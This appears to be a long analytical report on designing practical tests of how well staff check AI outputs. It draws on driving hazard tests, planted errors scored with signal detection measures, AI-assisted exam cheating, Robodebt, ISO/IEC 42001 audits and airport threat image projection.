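Driving tests include a much cheaper exercise. In a hazard perception test, a learner watches traffic filmed from the driver's seat and clicks when she sees danger developing. *How can we produce safer new drivers*, a review by the transport research organisation TRL, describes a British example. A cyclist comes round a bend towards the camera, beyond a parked car. Then a car appears behind the cyclist, and it will have to pull out to pass him just as the learner's own car reaches the parked one. A good driver responds to the cyclist, because it is too late once everyone is in the same stretch of road.

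In Britain's hazard test, learners get up to five points for responding early to a hazard in a clip and none for responding outside the scoring period. The government added the clips to the theory test in November 2002, while Wells and colleagues were conducting a large study of new drivers for the Department for Transport. The researchers could therefore compare people who had passed only the theory questions with people who had also passed the hazard test.

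Those who took the hazard test reported fewer crashes in their first year, but published accounts of the difference vary widely:

- Association for Psychological Science's *Learning How to Look Leads to Safer Drivers* quotes the psychologist Mark Horswill, who puts it at 11.3% for crashes on public roads, excluding those at low speed.
- TRL puts it at 17.4% when the count includes only crashes for which the driver accepted some blame.
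- Raftery and Wundersitz (2026), in *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, a review for the Australian and New Zealand road agencies, give 3% for what seems to be the same kind of crash.

The accounts agree that crashes fell, but any calculation of lives or money saved depends on which figure is right. TRL helped develop the test, so it has an interest in the higher figure. The drivers reported their own crashes, about half of those who received the first questionnaire didn't return it, and the two groups learned to drive at different times. The Department for Transport's summary of the study, *Cohort II*, warns that the associations it reports are not necessarily causal.

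Even so, this evidence is unusually relevant to a mandate because it concerns the effect of adding a requirement. Both groups had passed a theory test, so any benefit came on top of what a knowledge test achieves. The comparison doesn't show how well theory scores predict crashes. But TRL also cites the argument that learners already know most of the rules from years as passengers, and a test of what nearly everyone knows can't distinguish safe drivers from dangerous ones very well.

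Two Australian studies looked at individual drivers' results. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, found that Queensland drivers who failed the test were 25% more likely to crash in the following year (confidence interval 6% to 48%). The researchers chose the pass mark that best separated drivers who crashed from those who didn't, which probably makes the test look more predictive than it is.

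*Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (Boufous, Ivers and colleagues, 2011) used police records for 20,822 young drivers in New South Wales. Drivers who had failed the hazard test at least twice had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed on their first attempt. For the on-road test, drivers who had failed at least four times had 1.79 times the risk of those who passed on their first attempt. The hazard test, which shows film on a screen, therefore identified a high-risk group about as well as a real drive with an examiner, and after fewer failures.

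Other evidence is less favourable. Raftery and Wundersitz describe an American trial by Thomas and colleagues in which hazard test scores did not correlate with crashes over the next year. A 40-minute training session in the same trial raised scores but had no overall effect on crashes, although trained men crashed less than untrained men. Coaching can therefore be as much of a problem for practical tests as for written exams.

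Longer training may have a larger effect. Raftery and Wundersitz also describe a randomised trial of six weekly half-hour sessions, in which trained drivers braked hard less often and spent less time speeding about eight weeks later.

### Which features seem to matter

The more realistic tests didn't predict better, so how closely a test resembles the job doesn't explain these results. An on-road test resembles driving more than a film-based test does, and examining an actor resembles practising medicine more than answering questions about a written case does.

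How much a candidate has to notice for herself seems more important. In one version of the hazard test, the film cuts to a black screen just as a danger begins to develop, and the candidate says what will happen next. Raftery and Wundersitz report that experienced drivers do better than novices on this version, but not when the film freezes and the last picture stays visible. With the frozen picture, all candidates know that it contains something important and have time to look for it. An exam question about automation bias helps the recruiter in much the same way, because she then knows to look for it.

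Experienced drivers still outscore novices on the black-screen version when it is multiple choice, so that format is not necessarily what makes a written exam weak. An examiner can keep it as long as candidates have to notice the problem before they see the options.

Time pressure probably helps too, since a driver who spots a cyclist too late can still hit them. But response speed is a crude measure. A fast click doesn't show what the candidate saw, nervous people click earlier than confident ones, and candidates can cheat by clicking constantly. Asking candidates what happens next avoids these problems, although researchers disagree about which version better separates experienced drivers from novices.

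The argument for interactive exams comes mostly from medicine. A candidate can memorise a checklist, but she can't fully prepare for a patient who refuses treatment or an examiner who asks what she would do if the patient suddenly worsened. Interaction may matter more in testing a recruiter who uses a chatbot than one who works from a ranked list, because a chatbot can respond to the recruiter's doubts with a persuasive defence of its mistake.

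It also helps to test people at the points where they tend to go wrong. The written clinical decision cases did this, and Tamblyn and colleagues suggest choosing the practical cases in the same way. Apart from the comparison of black screens with frozen pictures, these studies didn't change one feature at a time, so how much each feature matters is still a matter of judgement. But an examiner who hands the recruiter a ranking and tells her to find the mistakes is giving her the same kind of help as the frozen picture.

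## How to build a practical test of AI use

A better test would resemble ordinary work. A recruiter, for example, would get a vacancy, a pile of applications, the AI system's ranking and a deadline, and would have to produce a shortlist with reasons. Some of the ranking would be wrong, but nobody would tell her which parts or how much.

Other professions already use tests with known answers hidden among ordinary cases. Airport security has a standardised one, the X-Ray Competency Assessment Test. *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* reports giving it to 80 certified screeners to check that the experimental groups were equally skilled. In Britain, everyone who reads screening mammograms for the National Health Service takes part each year in PERFORMS, a scheme that includes a set of test cases.

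### Choosing the tasks

The designer starts with the decisions the recruiter makes and the mistakes recruiters have made before. One vacancy in the test might attract people with foreign qualifications, which the system tends to misread. Another might be for an accountant when the provider's instructions cover only shop staff, so the recruiter should not use the ranking at all. Peh and colleagues add that the materials should contain every fact the work requires and no hint about what the examiner will mark.

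Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, provide a little evidence that drawing test content from the job helps. They trained US Navy robotics personnel to use AI systems and first tried to measure the results with general AI literacy tests. The 13 trainees in the second group scored much higher on short quizzes after each module than before it, but their scores on the general test did not rise significantly.

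The course ended with a competition that included multiple-choice questions about naval scenarios. In one, an AI model predicts landing gear failures, but the engineers' reports used to check it contain only vague phrases such as "general maintenance". The candidate has to work out how this affects the model. For the ten people with complete data, Bogart and colleagues compared both tests with three other tasks.

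| Task | Correlation with scenario test | Correlation with general test |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining their choices in writing | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Training a robot's image recognition | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Collecting and organising images | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The scenario test did better on two of the three tasks. With ten people, though, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.13 to 0.92. The naval setting may not be the reason for the difference, because the scenario questions also required more analysis than the general ones. The reason matters to employers because writing a new test for every occupation is expensive. The scenario test is also a written exam, in which candidates read about a problem that someone else has already found.

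### Planting the errors

The best source of planted errors is the system's own record of mistakes. If there isn't one, the designer can copy common types of error. Peh and colleagues use omissions and statements that the source doesn't support, both of which researchers often find in machine-written summaries. The ranking tool's summary might leave out an applicant's Polish accounting diploma or list a management job she never had.

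Each error needs a clear right answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Recruiters could disagree about whether a candidate should be ranked third or fifth, but not about whether the file contains a diploma.

The designer can't rely on the AI to make mistakes on request. When Peh and colleagues told a language model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused in all five attempts, and its explanation sometimes revealed the trap. They now have the model write an honest draft, then use ordinary code to insert the errors.

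The test also needs sound output that looks wrong. For example, the system might rank a candidate with no retail experience second because she has run a busy hospital canteen for eight years. A recruiter who rejects every unusual recommendation will wrongly reject her.

Deciding how many errors to plant is harder. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same problem among trained radiologists and airport screeners. A recruiter who catches 80% of the errors in a test full of them will therefore probably catch a smaller share at work.

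The test can still show who is better at catching errors. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people who did well when targets were common were also more accurate when targets were rare, and raised fewer false alarms.

A reasonable compromise might be 120 applications spread over several vacancies, with 20 of them clearly misplaced. At two minutes each, that takes four hours. A shorter test takes less time, but a few lucky catches can change the result.

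The designer must also decide when the recruiter sees the ranking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and 20 of them asked for the person's own answer before showing the advice. Comparing that answer with the final one shows whether the AI changed the person's mind. But people who form their own view first also defer less to the AI. If the recruiter sees the ranking first at work, she should see it first in the test. Otherwise, the test will make her judgment look more independent than it is at work.

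### Decisions to override or escalate

After catching an error, the recruiter has to decide whether to correct it herself or report it. The test should include errors she can correct, such as a single misread diploma, and errors she should report, such as a pattern that affects everyone with a career break.

Peh and colleagues mark this by listing the decisions in a task and who has the right to make each one. A candidate should refer any decision that isn't hers to the person who has that right, along with the relevant facts. Halting the recruitment when no written rule is being broken is too cautious, and they count it as a false alarm because she should have raised the matter with whoever decides.

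Some of these decisions should come up during the work. Halfway through, the store manager might write that the job now includes Sunday shifts, which makes part of the ranking outdated. Verí recommends changing one premise like this and watching what the candidate does, because coaching people for such a change is much harder than coaching them for a vocabulary question.

A practical test can only show what an employee does when she has the authority to overrule an AI's ranking. The examiner's instructions may give her that authority, while her manager at work expects her to ask first.

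### Scoring catches and false alarms

The number of planted errors a recruiter catches is the simplest score but a bad one, because she can catch every error by flagging every application, without learning anything about any of them. The score must also include false alarms, which here are sound placements she flags as wrong.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as finding weapons in X-ray images, combines the two rates in one measure of how well someone tells errors from sound output:

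d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for a proportion of 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1. Suppose two recruiters, Anna and Ben, each judge ten errors and ten sound placements.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Sound placements flagged | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
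| Correct decisions | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| d′ | 1.282 − 0.253 = 1.03 | 0.524 + 1.282 = 1.81 |

Anna scores higher if the examiner counts only the errors caught, but by d′ Ben is clearly better at telling errors from sound placements. Someone who flags all twenty has a d′ of zero. (The formula is undefined at rates of exactly 0 or 1, so testers usually add half to each count and one to each total.) Researchers have begun to score chatbot users this way. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment that mixed hallucinated answers with correct ones in a difficult quiz.

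d′ can fall when someone merely becomes more suspicious, although it is supposed to stay the same, and this weakness matters for Anna and Ben. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) told 31 airport screeners to flag bags more readily. The screeners' d′ fell, although they were no worse at the job. One possible reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to see than others, as some AI errors surely are.

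Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a second measure, d_a, which gives false alarms less weight:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

They suggest setting s to 0.5 for X-ray screening, which gives Anna a score of 1.46 and Ben 1.47. If checking a ranking is like screening bags, the two are about equally good and Anna is just more suspicious. The designer can find out which formula fits by asking candidates how sure they are about each application, because each level of confidence gives another pair of hit and false alarm rates to test the formulas against.

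Twenty applications are also too few to show that the two recruiters differ. The difference of 0.78 in d′ has a standard error of about 0.96, so it could easily be due to chance. At the same rates, each recruiter would have to judge roughly 120 applications, half of them errors, for the difference to be statistically significant.

### What a missed error costs

How suspicious a recruiter should be depends on the consequences of her mistakes. Suppose the system misplaces 50 of every 1,000 applicants, and Anna and Ben keep the rates they had in the test. Anna misses 5 errors and flags 570 sound placements, while Ben misses 15 and flags 95. Anna catches ten more errors but makes 475 more needless checks. If a check takes five minutes, that is about four hours of work for each extra error caught.

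A retail chain might reasonably prefer Ben, but a hospital that uses AI to calculate drug doses would probably prefer Anna, because it would accept 48 needless checks to stop one dangerous dose.

Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold. In a simplified version, which leaves out any separate benefit from correct decisions, the recruiter should flag a placement when what she sees is at least β times as likely with an error as with a sound placement:

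β = (share of sound placements / share of errors) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If 5% of placements are errors, the first fraction is 95/5, or 19. If a miss does as much harm as 19 needless checks, β is 1, and she should flag any placement that looks more like an error than a sound one. If a miss does as much harm as 190 needless checks, β is 0.1, and she should flag a placement even when the signs suggest fairly strongly that it is sound.

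If 20 of a test's 120 applications contain errors, the first fraction is 5, so a sensible candidate who works this out will be more suspicious in the test than at work. The examiner should therefore tell candidates how much a miss and a false alarm matter, and keep the two rates alongside the combined score. An employer can ask Ben to be more careful. If d′ is the right measure, he could then catch 90% of the errors while flagging only 30% of the sound placements, half as many as Anna. If d_a is right, catching 90% of the errors would mean flagging about as many sound placements as she does.

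### Serious errors and the pass mark

A candidate can score well on average despite doing something dangerous. Verí suggests that some behaviour should fail a candidate automatically, whatever her score. One example is giving an AI tool permission to change files when the task only requires reading them. For the recruiter, an example could be pasting CVs into an unapproved chatbot.

The list of such errors can easily grow too long. Peh and colleagues count an error as serious only if it meets four conditions:

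- it is in the finished work or in the record of how the candidate used the AI;
- it would mislead the person who receives the work, or harm or embarrass the organisation;
- the examiner can point to it;
- a competent person working without AI would almost never make it.

The last condition rules out failing someone for missing one planted error, because good recruiters overlook things too.

Strict rules also fail competent people. Peh and colleagues report results in six areas, and a candidate has to pass every area that a test covers. If a test covered all six and a good candidate had a 95% chance of passing each, independently of the others, she would have a 74% chance of passing overall. When they graded simulated candidates with one task per area, a candidate failed the whole test for a single careless fault. With two shorter tasks per area, a candidate could pass despite one such fault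 but still failed for leaking private information. Automatic failure therefore makes most sense for a few acts that nobody should commit even once.

For the rest of the score, experts can estimate what a barely competent recruiter would score, as they do for written exams. The designer should check their estimate by giving the test to experienced recruiters known to do good work. If many of them fail, the pass mark is too high or the test is poor.

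Even with 120 applications, Ben's d′ of 1.81 would have a margin of error of about 0.7. A candidate just below the pass mark should get another set of applications before her employer takes work away from her.

Peh and colleagues leave speed out of the score, because someone who sends the AI's output without reading it will always finish first. A deadline is still useful if it resembles deadlines at work, because it makes candidates choose what to check, as they have to do every day on the job.

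### Verí's four layers

Verí would put a task like this at the end of a longer assessment, with a separate result for each layer.

| Layer | What it assesses | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic knowledge of AI | The short form of AICOS, or GLAT |
| 2 | Checking what AI claims | A questionnaire on critical thinking, with a short checking task where performance matters |
| 3 | How people rely on AI | A questionnaire straight after a realistic problem |
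| 4 | Controlling AI in a particular job | A work task with limited permissions, a faulty assumption to recover from and an independent review |

Separate results make it easier to decide what training someone needs. If the recruiter knows a lot about AI but accepts false claims, another lecture on how it works probably won't help her. The questionnaires suit this purpose better than certification.

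Nobody has yet shown that the four layers identify safe users better than a single work task does. For an employer that can't afford all four, the best combination is probably the work task and a few knowledge questions. The employer can use the questions to find out cheaply who doesn't know the rules, and the task to see who applies them.

### When the candidate can ask an AI for help

So far, the only AI in the test has been the ranking system. Many jobs also give people a chatbot, and a realistic test would have to allow one. But then a candidate can paste in the whole task and submit the chatbot's reply.

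Peh and colleagues call the chance of passing a question in this way its AI floor, c. Let F be the chance that a person can do the human part of the task. If everyone who can't do it copies the AI's answer instead, the chance of passing is

P = c + (1 − c)F

Psychologists use the same formula for guessing in multiple-choice exams. A blind guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, but the AI floor can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a weak candidate can do the human part 20% of the time and a strong one 80%. With a floor of 0.5, the weak candidate passes 60% of the time and the strong one 90%, so the gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 30.

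A high floor also means the test needs more questions. For candidates who could do the human part about half the time, a test with a floor of c needs (1 + c)/(1 − c) times as many questions to be as precise as a test with no floor. That is one and a half times as many with a floor of 0.2 and three times as many with a floor of 0.5. The increase is larger for weaker candidates.

The designer can estimate the floor before anyone takes the test by repeatedly giving the question to the AI alone. After five failures in a row, the floor could still be as high as 0.45. Showing with 95% confidence that the floor is below 0.10 takes 29 failures without a pass, because an AI with a 10% chance of passing would fail 29 times in a row less than 5% of the time.

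These runs have to include the most effective low-effort strategy as well as the simplest one. For example, candidates might paste the task into the AI in pieces, or forward each new message to it as it arrives.

### What the AI could do alone

In October 2026, Peh and colleagues ran a current commercial model about 700 times while designing their own test. Many familiar ways of making a task hard did not stop the model from completing it.

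| Difficulty | What the AI did without human help |
|---|---|
| Facts in a side panel or behind a button | Full marks once someone pasted them in, in 5 of 5 runs on each of three tasks |
| A rule in the written materials | Followed it in 10 of 10 runs |
| A calculation with several steps | Correct in 5 of 5 runs |
| Two figures that contradict each other | Pointed out the conflict in 10 of 10 runs |
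| Errors in a draft, with the source supplied | Corrected all of them in 10 of 10 runs, and in 5 of 5 on another task |
| Pressure or disagreement in the materials | Took the careful course in every run on two tasks |
| Weak instructions to an AI agent | The agent acted safely in every run |

The result for errors in a draft points to a problem with the recruiter's test. If she can paste the ranking and the CVs into a chatbot, it may find the misread diploma for her. The examiner can ban other AI tools, which is fair if her employer also bans them but otherwise makes the test less like her job. The employer might also consider having a second AI system do this check first, rather than relying on a recruiter who has 36 seconds per application.

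Some features did stop candidates from succeeding by copying the AI's answers. Peh and colleagues reveal information during the task, or present requests one at a time, so that a candidate can't paste everything in at the start. Simply copying the AI's answer failed on ten of their first 16 questions, but only three of those ten held up under all conditions against the best lazy strategies they could construct.

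Many of their questions therefore have a second part, which the candidate answers with the AI switched off. After she has submitted her shortlist, the examiner might ask why she moved one applicant up, or what she told the store manager about the Sunday shifts. The examiner has already marked the work, so her answer is right if it describes that work accurately, even if the work is wrong. As a precedent, Peh and colleagues cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted.

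This is a sensible way to find people who send work they haven't read. It doesn't show that someone has checked the work, since a person can carefully read and remember a wrong shortlist and still believe it. It may also favour people who write fluently.

The evidence for this approach is thin. In one check of the grading rules, only one of 155 copied answers reached the passing standard. But the candidates were simulated, an AI assistant marked the 700 runs, and the designers had revised their questions until the same model failed them. The designers routinely screen new questions with only five runs. They are developing the test commercially and have no evidence yet that its results predict how people work in real jobs.

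### Unsupervised online quizzes

Many literacy programmes end with a multiple-choice quiz that staff take at their desks. The floor must be close to 1 for most questions on such a quiz. If it were 0.95, the formula would call for 39 times as many questions, which is more than any quiz could include in practice.

People cheat on such tests, even when the subject is AI. KPMG Australia fined an audit partner $10,000 for uploading training material to an AI tool to answer questions in an internal course on AI, according to City AM's *KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat on internal training*. The full number of cases at the firm is unknown, but Cyber Daily's *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine* (2026) reports that it had found 28 cases of staff using AI to cheat on internal exams since July.

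An employee may not even have to copy the questions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three AI agents that operate a web browser. In February 2026, Perplexity's agent completed one version of an online survey in all ten attempts and Claude's in five, while Gemini's never finished. A survey has no right answers, but an agent that can click through one can presumably click through a compliance quiz too.

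Remote supervision is of limited help. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026) describes an earlier study that looked at behaviour such as selecting text or leaving the exam window during a supervised online exam. About a third of the students showed patterns that could point to cheating with AI, though some of them may have had innocent reasons.

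The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) decided to hold its scheduled exams in exam centres from March 2026, except in countries without them. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* cites the security of remote exams as technology evolves. An employer can similarly have staff take a short quiz in a meeting room with their phones away. Staff can still learn from a quiz taken at their desks, but the score is little evidence of what they know.

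### How long a test stays valid

Tests about AI go out of date quickly. Bogart and colleagues borrowed a general test and dropped some of its questions, partly because the answers were no longer true. One question was based on the idea that people are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems, and another on the idea that an ironic remark could expose a machine.

A practical test can become outdated when the supplier updates the AI system. For example, a new version of a system that ranks job applicants may stop misreading foreign diplomas and start overrating people who use certain phrases. The errors planted in the test are then the old version's errors, and a recruiter can pass by looking for problems that no longer occur. If the new version makes fewer mistakes, she may also miss a larger share of those that remain, because rare errors are harder to notice.

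Where candidates can use a chatbot, a new model also changes the AI floor. Even small edits to a task can change it. On one of Peh and colleagues' tasks, the AI made a particular mistake in 9 of 10 runs, but in only 4 of 10 after they added six facts that had no bearing on the human part of the task. They treat every change of model as a new version of the test, which means running the AI alone on each question again and dropping those it can now pass. They also need some questions in both versions to compare scores.

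Questions that depend on an action or on information that arrives late should stay useful longer, because a better model doesn't give a candidate facts that haven't arrived yet. A certificate should still name the system and version its holder worked with. After a major update, the employer could give the holder a shorter test on the kinds of error the new version makes.

### A study to find out whether the test works

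None of this design work shows that people who pass make fewer mistakes at work. Breast screening offers a model for checking this, because the people who read the mammograms take test cases every year and the health service records how many cancers they find.

Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, compared 447 readers' PERFORMS test scores with their real-life screening results over three years. Readers who found many cancers at work tended to score higher on the test than readers who found few cancers and recalled many healthy women. The relationship was modest. Dividing readers into four groups by their real-life results accounted for about 4% of the variation in test scores.

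In *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test*, Chen and James (2020) found that readers with unusually poor test results detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the others. A test that correlates only weakly with real-life performance can therefore still identify a group whose work deserves a closer look.

The outcome measure for the recruiter's test could be the share of real AI errors each person accepts and the share of sound placements she overturns. Verí suggests examining samples of completed work after 30 and 60 days. Experienced recruiters would reread the applications in those samples without seeing the test scores or the AI's ranking. Supervisors' judgements would be cheaper, but they didn't predict hospital patients' survival, so a count of errors seems safer.

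Everyone who takes the test should stay in the study, whatever their score, and employers shouldn't see the results until the study ends. Otherwise low scorers may get extra help or lose access to the system, which would make the test look less predictive than it is.

The study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 between test scores and performance at work, and about 194 for a correlation of 0.20. The outcome measure will be noisy. If its reliability is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.21, which takes about 170 people to detect. Two hundred recruiters from several employers would therefore be a reasonable minimum. They should also take a written test, so that the researchers can see whether the practical test predicts anything the cheaper test doesn't, though a small advantage would take a larger study to detect.

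Rereading the applications takes the most time. If 5% of placements are wrong, finding 20 errors per recruiter means rereading 400 applications for each one, or 80,000 in all. At five minutes per application, that is about 6,700 hours. Planting errors in live work would require far fewer applications, but it needs safeguards so that the errors don't harm real applicants.

To find out whether requiring the test also reduces errors, the employers would have to randomly assign recruiters to take it now or after the study. Suppose the requirement cut the share of errors that recruiters accept from 40% to 30%, and individual recruiters' rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The study would need about 100 recruiters in each group to detect that difference.

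## Checking organisations and live work

A practical test covers only the decisions that its candidate makes. The retail chain that employs the recruiter makes many of the others, and may decide which rankings she checks. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the chain sends her only the rankings that the tool marks as uncertain, she can't catch mistakes in the rest, however skilled she is.

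She also sees one vacancy at a time, which makes some faults hard to notice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that assesses job applicants but makes more transcription errors for some than for others. The staff who handle applications can ignore the system's assessment and make their own. A second group monitors the whole system and can stop it. A third is responsible for compliance and can also suggest fixes for unfairness. An employer could test everyone who handles applications and still have nobody in the other two groups.

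### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did harm mainly because of what senior officials decided and concealed. The scheme automated a fixed rule and used no machine learning, but organisations that deploy AI make the same kinds of decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated six people connected with the scheme, describes how it worked. From 2015, the Department of Human Services looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. It divided each person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the average with what they had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, they had to show that their reports were right or repay benefits.

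Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she was out of work, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. The system would average her earnings to $1,000 a fortnight and treat her as having hidden that amount in every fortnight she was out of work.

Officials had reason to doubt the method before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services, a separate department, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The commission found that a general manager at Human Services then deliberately misled Social Services officials by telling them the scheme wouldn't use averaging. In March 2015 a cabinet committee approved the scheme, as one of 51 proposals in the social services budget, based on a document that didn't disclose the averaging.

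Frontline staff noticed the problem too. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes how Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, began raising concerns about averaged income with her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016. According to The Canberra Times, she retired in mid-2017 after no one acted on her warnings. She would presumably have passed an exam on the subject, but her knowledge wasn't enough to stop the scheme.

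The National Anti-Corruption Commission lists four main factors behind the general manager's misconduct: the responsible branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, a rushed timetable, unreasonable pressure to deliver, and a failure to involve the department's own lawyers properly. Legal training might therefore have helped, but the commission considers a written opinion from an independent legal adviser, before any such proposal goes to cabinet, the most effective remedy. It thinks competent advice would very likely have stopped the scheme, at least until parliament changed the law. The *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff and a public body with the power to audit automated decisions.

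Outside checks can also fail. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, examined Robodebt in 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. The anti-corruption investigators later found that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The scheme continued until 2019, when the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government later cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid the money. Auditors of an organisation's use of AI also risk seeing only what its managers choose to disclose.

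### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit checks

An employer can ask an outside body to certify how it manages AI. The main international standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI, together called its AI management system.

Cyberday's *7.2*, a software vendor's paraphrase of the clause on competence, sets out what the organisation has to do about people whose work affects its AI systems:

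- decide what competence each role requires;
- confirm that the people in those roles have it, through suitable education, training or experience;
- correct any gaps, for example with training, and evaluate whether the correction worked;
- keep records as evidence.

The audit has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*. In the first, which usually takes a day or two, the auditor reviews policies and other documents to see whether the organisation is ready. In the second, the auditor typically interviews staff and watches the procedures in operation.

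At the retail chain, an auditor would ask what a recruiter must be able to do before she oversees the ranking tool, and how the chain knows she can do it. The second stage could also show that she has 36 seconds per application, which an exam would not show. But the chain could answer the question about competence with exam certificates. Under Cyberday's wording, training is an acceptable way to confirm competence, so an organisation could pass the audit with the same quiz whose value is in doubt. The requirement to evaluate whether training worked is more demanding if the auditor insists on evidence from people's work.

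Certifiers have their own incentives, because the organisations they audit are also their customers. ISO (2025) has published a separate standard for them, ISO/IEC 42006. NABCB, the Indian body that accredits certifiers, based its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) on that standard. The checklist allows certifiers to lecture on publicly available courses if they give only generic information, but this exemption doesn't cover in-house training for a client. That makes it harder for a certifier to sell the retail chain an AI literacy course and then certify that the chain's staff are competent.

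### Evidence from safety certificates

Nobody appears to have measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification reduces harm from AI. The closest evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, an older standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it certifies procedures, so a workplace could in principle meet it and still have many injuries.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces. The study covered roughly 300 certified sites, according to *Prioritizing people*, a publication by the certification company BSI. Certified sites were safer on average for two reasons. Sites that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable sites, and certification itself appeared to reduce them further. The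 researchers matched certified sites with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injury numbers changed. They estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

Suppose ordinary sites have 10 injuries a year per 100 workers and the sites that seek certification have 8. If certification cuts injuries by 20%, certified sites will have 6.4, or 36% fewer than ordinary sites. A client who chooses a certified contractor benefits from the whole 36% difference. A government that required every site to be certified could expect a 20% reduction at most, and perhaps less, because sites that want a certificate probably put more effort into the procedures than sites that need one to stay open.

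Matching can't remove every difference between sites. A new manager who takes safety seriously might apply for certification and also replace the old machines, and any improvement from the new machines would then look like an effect of certification. Certification could also change how many injuries a site reports. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found better safety after certification among 211 American manufacturers, but some studies of certified firms have not found fewer injuries.

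Even so, this is fairly good evidence that checking an organisation's procedures can reduce harm. AI may be a harder case because its errors can be harder to notice. A factory manager usually finds out when a worker breaks an arm, but the retail chain may never learn that its tool ranked a good candidate too low. A management system can't correct errors that nobody detects, so certification will probably do more for AI safety in organisations that also measure errors in live work.

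### Planted threats at airports

Airports have the most developed way of checking live work. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener suspects something, she presses a button, and the system immediately shows her whether the threat was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image. She is tested while doing her ordinary job, with passengers waiting, unlike in an exam with planted errors.

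In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 46% higher odds of catching an item. If an average screener catches 79%, a screener one standard deviation above average would catch about 85%.

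This result is useful because the covert tests used real objects and screeners didn't know when one was coming. But it isn't strictly a prediction, because the researchers averaged each screener's results from the six months before and after a covert test. The airport also discussed the outcome with each screener, which may have changed how she worked afterwards. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.31 between results on planted images and covert tests in one set of data and none in another.

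A score on planted images is also reliable only if it is based on many images. In the first half-year, 159 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.8, which Buser and colleagues treat as the minimum for decisions with consequences for individuals. By the last half-year, reaching 0.8 took 324 images, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. More images were needed mainly because nearly everyone had become good at spotting planted threats, so the scores no longer separated people well. Screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images.

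Some planted images are easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic in some way. A gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it, or a bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe. The effect on scores seems small. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) estimated that without badly aligned images, the miss rate at one airport would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. But a screener's score on planted images overstates the share of real threats she would catch, because the real items in covert tests were harder to find.

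Under EU rules, many airports take screeners off X-ray work if they miss too many planted threats. The screeners must then retrain and pass an image interpretation test before they return. These airports use the test to follow up on poor live performance, whereas with an AI literacy certificate the exam replaces checks on live performance.

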